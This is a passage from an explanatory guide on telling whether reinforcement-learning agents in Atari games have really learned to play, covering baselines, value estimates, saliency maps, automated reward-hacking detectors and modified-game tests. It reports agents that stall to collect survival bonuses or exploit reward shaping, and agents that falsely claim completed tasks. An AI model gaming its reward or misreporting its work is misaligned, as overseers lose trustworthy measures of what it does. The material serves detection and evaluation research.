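Bellemare and colleagues also suggest a scale on which the worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 1:

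(agent's score − worst baseline) / (best baseline − worst baseline)

The 37 baselines are random play, 18 single actions, and 18 single actions with some randomness. A score of 1 matches the best baseline, so only a score clearly above 1 is evidence of competence. In Freeway, the best learning agent scores 19.1/22.5, or about 0.85, so it has not shown any skill beyond holding the joystick in one direction. In Tennis, an agent that refuses to serve scores exactly 1, but about 154 per cent on the usual scale based on random play and a human. The Pong agents scored clearly above 1, though they still lost by about 19 points.

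Behaviour counts are more useful when compared with the same counts for baselines. If random play visits as many different situations as the trained agent, the agent's high variety is weak evidence of learning.

### The agent's own predictions

Many agents estimate their expected return from the current situation, and an experimenter can plot this estimate beside the replay. In Tennis, an agent that will never serve should predict 0 throughout. With γ = 0.99, a point expected in 60 steps should add about 0.55 to the estimate, and the estimate should rise as the point approaches. In Breakout, one early deep Q-network's estimate rose from about 17 to 21 just before the ball broke through to the top of the wall, where it could hit many bricks in a row.

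The timing of these changes is more informative than the level of the estimate. Discounting makes a distant win worth very little, so a skilled player far from winning would also predict almost 0. With a survival bonus, an agent that stalls forever should predict a high return, which looks like confidence. An estimate that rises before the agent scores is better evidence that the agent has learned which situations lead to points.

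Some agents estimate a separate value for each action, which can help explain why a tennis agent does not serve. If serving is rated well below 0 and waiting at 0, the agent has probably learned that serving loses points. If both are near 0, it may never have learned what serving does. However, a low estimate for serving may date from early in training, because the agent has had no reason to serve since.

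The estimates can also be wrong. An experimenter can check them against the discounted rewards that followed in the recordings, but this tests only the predictions for actions the agent took. It can't show what would have happened if the agent had served.

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* shows which parts of the screen most affect a network's output. To make one, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small patch of the screen and measured how much the output changed. If *u* is the list of scores the network gives to the possible actions and *u*′ is the list after blurring, the saliency of the patch is

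½‖*u* − *u*′‖²

which is half the sum of the squared changes. Repeating this across the screen gives a map for the policy, and doing the same with the predicted return gives a map for the value estimate.

Their Pong agent beat the computer more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. From the replays, the researchers thought the agent was luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. But while the agent lined up the shot, the map highlighted its own paddle and hardly anything else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent was following a precise routine that worked because the game was so predictable.

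Greydanus and colleagues also tested the method on agents with a known flaw. They trained some agents to copy an expert agent while pixels at the top of the screen revealed what the expert would do. Control agents saw random values in those pixels. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps clearly differed in all three games tested.

They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. With ordinary video, 11 chose the control agent. With saliency maps added, 18 did, and the other 13 chose the wrong agent or couldn't tell. All the students saw the ordinary videos first, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same play twice.

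Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object that researchers use saliency maps to support explanations they never test. They found 46 claims based on such maps in 11 papers. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested some stories of this kind. In Breakout, a map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. If so, the highlight should have followed the gap when the researchers moved it sideways or mirrored the wall. It did not reliably follow, so it depended at least partly on location. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score. Changing that number in different ways harmed the agent's play to different degrees, yet the maps stayed much the same.

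Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them. Their criticism also applies to the Pong agent's supposed routine, which can't be established without seeing what the agent does when the ball takes an unfamiliar path. Delfosse and colleagues cite evidence that Pong agents can learn misaligned policies that explanations of this kind fail to reveal. A map that highlights the ball during a long rally is a reason to suspect that the agent is tracking it, but the agent could be doing so to win the point or just to keep the rally going.

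### Automated review

Nobody can watch every game, so researchers have tried to detect reward hacking automatically. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 episodes from Atari games, simulated robots and other tasks. Experts had judged that 21.3 per cent of these episodes involved reward hacking. The detectors flagged 81.7 per cent of the hacked episodes, and 78.4 per cent of their flags were correct. That is about 375 correct flags, 84 misses and 103 false alarms.

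If only 5 per cent of episodes had involved hacking, most of the flags would have been false at the same error rates. The data are also in some doubt, because the paper elsewhere describes all 2,156 episodes as free of hacking.

These detectors are poorly suited to finding idle play. The most important one compares the training reward with a separate measure of the true objective, but an experimenter who has that measure can already see that the agent isn't scoring. Another estimates how likely each action is given the previous two, then flags games that are unusually hard to predict. If a no-op follows two other no-ops 80 per cent of the time in normal play, an agent that only ever chooses no-ops is very easy to predict, so this detector would not flag it.

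*RefGlitch-Bench* (Yu, Wiens and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose models could find visual faults, such as a missing arm or a floating character, in 1,000 game frames, half of which had a fault. The table shows three of the results, with counts calculated from the published rates. The reference was a normal frame that a person had chosen from the same video.

| Model | Faults found, out of 500 | False alarms, out of 500 |
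|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, frame alone | 170 | 23 |
| GPT-5, with reference | 320 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reference | 490 | 355 |

These models are no longer the best available, so current ones may do better. But idle play could be harder to spot than a missing arm, because each frame can look normal and a reviewer has to follow events over time. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (2026) found that locating and describing faults in full videos was still very difficult for the models it tested.

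Written records may be no easier to judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether model judges could tell real successes from false ones when agents claimed to have completed customer-service tasks or everyday tasks in apps. On one benchmark, no judge scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, not even a judge given the full task specification. On another, the judges saw only the sequence of actions, without the agent's own account, and GPT-4o's best result was 0.537.

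The instructions given to a reviewer can also hide the problem. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Tan, Yan and Yang (2025) converted a Pong agent's movements into text and asked a language model to pick out the critical moments and suggest better actions. The model identified mistakes such as a paddle too far to the left to reach the ball. But its instructions were to treat a moment as critical if the action was likely to end the episode early. A reviewer with those instructions will look for missed balls and could easily overlook an agent that returns every ball but never tries to win.

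None of these studies measured how often a model correctly recognises an idle game-player. Before relying on a model for this, an experimenter should test it on recordings of agents whose behaviour is known. The recordings should include agents that win by playing patiently as well as agents that do nothing, because a model that flags every quiet game will catch all the idle agents but wrongly flag the patient winners too.

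## Changing the game to test the agent

In a recording of Pong, an agent that follows the ball looks almost the same as one that copies the opponent's paddle. The computer moves that paddle towards the ball, so the two are nearly always at the same height. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a 99.6 per cent correlation between the heights of the ball and the paddle in 100,000 frames of random play. To tell the agents apart, an experimenter has to break that link, for instance by hiding the opponent, which removes the paddle that one agent copies but still lets the other follow the ball.

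Delfosse and colleagues noticed the problem because they had built agents whose decisions people can read. Each agent lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distances between them, and chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those numbers. In Pong, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on this console, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

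They then made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the readable agents and ordinary neural networks, which had won comfortably in the normal game, fell to roughly random play. Saliency maps had not revealed this weakness, since they highlighted the ball and both paddles. But the game was still playable. Readable agents trained without the opponent in their inputs could play when it was invisible, and they averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, about the same as before.

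Similarly, several explanations of idle play can fit every recorded game and still predict different behaviour in a changed game.

### What each test should show

The table gives the expected results for a skilled agent that wins, a staller that keeps the game going without scoring, and an idle agent that does nothing useful.

| Test | Skilled agent | Staller | Idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the survival bonus out of the score | Beats the trivial baselines | Scores no better than they do, in longer games | Matches constant no-op |
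| Lengthen the time limit | Scores more, or finishes more games | Plays on without scoring | Waits longer |
| Start one move from scoring | Scores | Plays safe | Misses the chance |
| Force the serve | Plays as usual | Keeps the rally going | Loses the point |
| Weaken or freeze the opponent | Wins by more | May score by accident | Still does not score |
| Retrain briefly without the bonus | Changes little | Scores sooner than a new network | Scores no sooner than a new network |

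Reda and colleagues left the survival bonus out of the score when they tested their walker. This does not change how the agent plays, but it stops long games from looking good just because they are long. This takes almost no work, so it should come first, and the other tests should use the same score.

A longer time limit shows how unfinished games would have ended. An agent that wins a point every 1,000 steps will have about five points after 5,000 steps and ten after 10,000, while an agent that only stalls will still have none. If the agent can see the clock, shortening the limit is safer, because an agent trained on 1,000-step games has never seen a clock reading of 5,000. An agent that waits until the end to score should score earlier in a shorter game.

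Some benchmarks fix the playing time so that survival can't earn extra chances to score. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gave vision-language models 30 seconds per run on each of 20 Atari games, restarting any game that ended early. In earlier tests without a fixed time, a prompt told models that avoiding bombs was the top priority in the shooting game Phoenix, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score rose from 177.9 to 195.4. This is weak evidence that survival drove the scores, since similar runs had a standard deviation of about 107. The prompt also raised the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's written reasoning that focused on survival from 19 to 25 per cent, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 34 to 16 per cent.

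The experimenter can start a game one move from scoring by loading a saved emulator state. The position must let the agent either score or prolong the rally. In Pong, a ball that hits the middle of the paddle comes back flat and is easy to return, while one that hits the outer three pixels at either end comes back steeply. If the opponent is already out of position, even an agent that is stalling will score with a flat return, so the test should start from a position where only a steep shot scores. If the agent may be avoiding only the winning point, the experimenter can load the same position at 10–5 and at 20–5, one point from winning. Longer rallies at 20–5 would suggest that the agent is avoiding that point.

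A small program can force a serve by pressing the fire button whenever the game has waited for two seconds. A tennis agent that avoids serving because it loses rallies should then fall from 0 towards −24, the score of random play. This test would help to interpret a result from Delfosse and colleagues, whose readable agents, with some human guidance, averaged 0.0 in Tennis in each of three training runs. Delfosse and colleagues count this as slightly better than the neural networks' −0.9, but an agent that never serves would also score 0.

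A milder version of this test is to send the agent text messages about rewards and lost lives. Fu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes stalled in Breakout because it did not launch the next ball. It averaged 2.3 points with the messages and 1.5 without them. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well either way, so the weaker model probably stalled because it didn't recognise that it had to launch the ball.

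The format of the game history also affected how often the model idled. When Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the whole game as one long conversation, 48.8 per cent of its turns in the second half of each run contained only no-ops. When the same model played the same game with a short selection of recent and important moments instead, the figure was 0.7 per cent.

A weaker opponent should increase a skilled agent's winning margin. But if the opponent stands still, an agent that only returns the ball will score too, because its safe shots get past. Freezing the opponent is therefore a poor test of whether an agent can attack, though it is useful for checking whether the agent can return the ball. Replacing the opponent with another of similar strength helps identify agents that can beat only one opponent, like the blocker that won by collapsing.

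A test that briefly retrains the agent should compare it with both a new network and the old agent trained for the same time with the bonus still in place. The second comparison shows whether extra practice alone would have been enough.

The new reward should be the game's own points, because a shaped reward can introduce a new form of idle play. In Skiing, Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the agent's distance from the two flags of the next gate, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then added a reward for speed. With this kind of guidance, agents averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 without it and about −4,300 for people.

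### Modified Atari games

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) provides 50 ready-made changes to 16 Atari games. The games' source code isn't public, so it changes values in the console's memory while a game is running. In the Lazy Enemy version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still after it returns the ball, until the agent hits the ball back. Finding the right value to change took some care, because the console stores the paddle's position in two places and the game keeps overwriting one of them.

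PPO agents trained on the original games for 10 million frames and were then tested on both versions. New agents were also trained on the changed games. At least three people per game practised on the original and then played both versions. The table shows average scores for six of the changes.

| Change | PPO, original game | Same agents, changed game | PPO trained on changed game | People, original and changed | Random play, changed game |
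|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent waits after its return | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7, −12.2 | −20.1 |
| Freeway: all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7, 29.3 | 0 |
| Boxing: player has one working arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6, −12.8 | −10.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592, 6,149 | 135 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344, 12,200 | 0 |
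| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320, 50,000 | 0 |

In Lazy Enemy Pong, the agents went from winning by 16 points to losing by 12.6. Agents trained on the changed game won by 18, so it was playable. The original agents still won about eight points per game, compared with about one for random play.

Kangaroo shows why more than one control is useful. The player has to climb to a baby kangaroo while monkeys attack, but punching monkeys can earn about 4.5 times as many points as reaching the baby. The original agents learned to punch, so they scored nothing once the monkeys were removed. Agents trained without monkeys also scored nothing, although people averaged 12,200, so it was still possible to score. When the agents started on a random floor, sometimes close to the baby, they learned to reach it. The agents trained without monkeys had therefore probably failed because of poor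 exploration.

A lower score is harder to interpret if the change also makes the game harder. In one-armed Boxing, for example, people did worse too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrates on changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. In the study, agents played 30 episodes of each version of 17 games, and about 130 people were tested on 15 of those games.

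To allow for changes in difficulty, they subtracted the score of random play. If *A* and *A*′ are the agent's scores in the original and changed games, and *R* and *R*′ are the scores of random play, the relative change in performance is

((*A*′ − *R*′) − (*A* − *R*)) / |*A* − *R*|

A value of 0 means no change, and −1 means the agent has fallen to the level of random play. For the PPO agents in the table, random play scores about −20.7 in ordinary Pong, so the change is (7.5 − 36.7)/36.7, or about −0.8. When testing for idle play, subtracting the score of the best trivial baseline would be better, because that score can be well above random play's.

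People improved in 13 of the 15 games, while the agents did worse in most. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the six standard algorithms, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15. In Lazy Enemy Pong, four algorithms that had won the original game by 18 to 20 points lost by 15 to 18. A fifth, C51, had won by 5 and lost by 13. IMPALA had won the original by only 9 points, but it still won the changed game by 6. The original scores were a poor guide to which agents could manage without the opponent's movements.

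These tests have since become much faster to run. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games so that experimenters can directly edit the rules, rewards and object positions. An agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, which makes it practical to train a new agent on every changed game as a control. In tests on 15 games, PPO agents still did worse after most changes.

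### When a skilled agent fails the test

Failing a changed game does not show that an agent was idle in the original. Blüml and colleagues tested two versions of Freeway in which all the cars stand still, which should make the road easier to cross. M-DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network, played the ordinary game very well, scoring 34. It scored 40 in one changed version and 0.4 in the other. It may have failed the second because it had learned to wait for cars to pass, and stationary cars never do. A recording of those failed games might look just like idle play.

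The most useful control is an agent already known to be skilled. If it also fails the test, the change is probably too unfamiliar for failure to be good evidence that the suspected staller hasn't learned to play. Training a new agent on the changed game shows whether the algorithm can learn it. Testing several saved checkpoints can show when a weakness appeared. For example, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests Breakout agents on altered colours every million training steps.

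Human results show whether the changed game still makes sense to a player, but they should be interpreted with caution. In the 2025 study, people played the changed version last, after 25 to 30 minutes on the original, so practice may explain part of their improvement. Blüml and colleagues suggest that tiredness may explain the lower scores in Ms. Pac-Man.

Delfosse and colleagues warn in *JAXtari* that some changes also alter the best policy. In the modified Bank Heist, police cars chase the player constantly, but each robbery is worth more. All five standard algorithms tested on it scored 0, and people did slightly worse than in the original game. The zeros could reflect a harder game as much as a flaw in the agents.

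An idle agent can also pass a test by ignoring the change. A tennis agent that never serves will score 0 whatever the colour of the court. *PerturBot* (2026), a study of robot arms, addresses a similar problem by pairing changes that should not affect an action with changes that should. A robot without a camera on its wrist was better at avoiding a distracting object, but it selected the requested object in only 48 per cent of trials, compared with 90 per cent for the paper's own method. An equivalent test in Pong would change the background colour, which should make no difference, and then reverse the ball's vertical direction, which should send the paddle the other way.

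### A worked diagnosis

In this invented example, an agent trains on a version of Pong in which each game is a single rally. It receives a reward of 0.1 for every step and 1 for winning the point, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a limit of 5,000 steps. In 100 test games, it wins none, loses 4 and is still rallying at the limit in the other 96. It is not idle, because an agent that pressed nothing would lose within seconds.

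The agent might be patient and need more time, it might be stalling when it could win, or it might have learned only to return the ball. The experimenter writes down what each explanation predicts before running four tests. The first three use 100 games each.

| Test | Patient player | Staller able to win | Can only return the ball | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit to 50,000 steps | Many wins | No wins | No wins | 0 wins, 34 losses, 66 unfinished |
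| Start just before a winning shot | Usually wins | Usually plays safe | Usually plays safe | 3 wins |
| Freeze the opponent at the top of the screen | Usually wins | Wins unless it aims at the opponent | Usually wins | 88 wins |
| Retrain on points alone until it wins 10% of games | Almost no training needed | About 0.2 million steps | Several million steps, but fewer than a new network | 2.6 million steps |

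As a control, the experimenter gives a skilled agent the same starting positions and the same frozen opponent. It wins 91 games in one test and 97 in the other, so both tests are fair. A new network trained on points alone needs 6.1 million steps to win 10 per cent of its games, while the old agent wins none after another 2.6 million steps with the bonus still in place.

The tests with a longer limit and with starts near a winning shot make it very unlikely that the agent is just a patient player. It won none of 100 long games, so its true winning rate is probably below 3 per cent. The test with a frozen opponent shows that the agent follows the ball, since an agent that copied the opponent's paddle would have missed most returns.

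Only the retraining helps distinguish the two remaining explanations. The agent learned to win in less than half the time a new network needed, as expected if it could already return the ball, but it took much longer than expected if it already knew how to win. An agent that knew how to win but had been stalling might still take this long if its policy had become so fixed that it hardly ever tried an attacking shot.

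Suppose the two explanations were equally likely before the retraining. If the agent can only return the ball, a result like this has, say, a 60 per cent chance; if it could win points but is stalling, the chance is 10 per cent. The probability that it can only return the ball is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 per cent. The 60 and 10 per cent figures are guesses, so the experimenter reports roughly 85 per cent confidence that the agent has learned to return the ball but not to win points.
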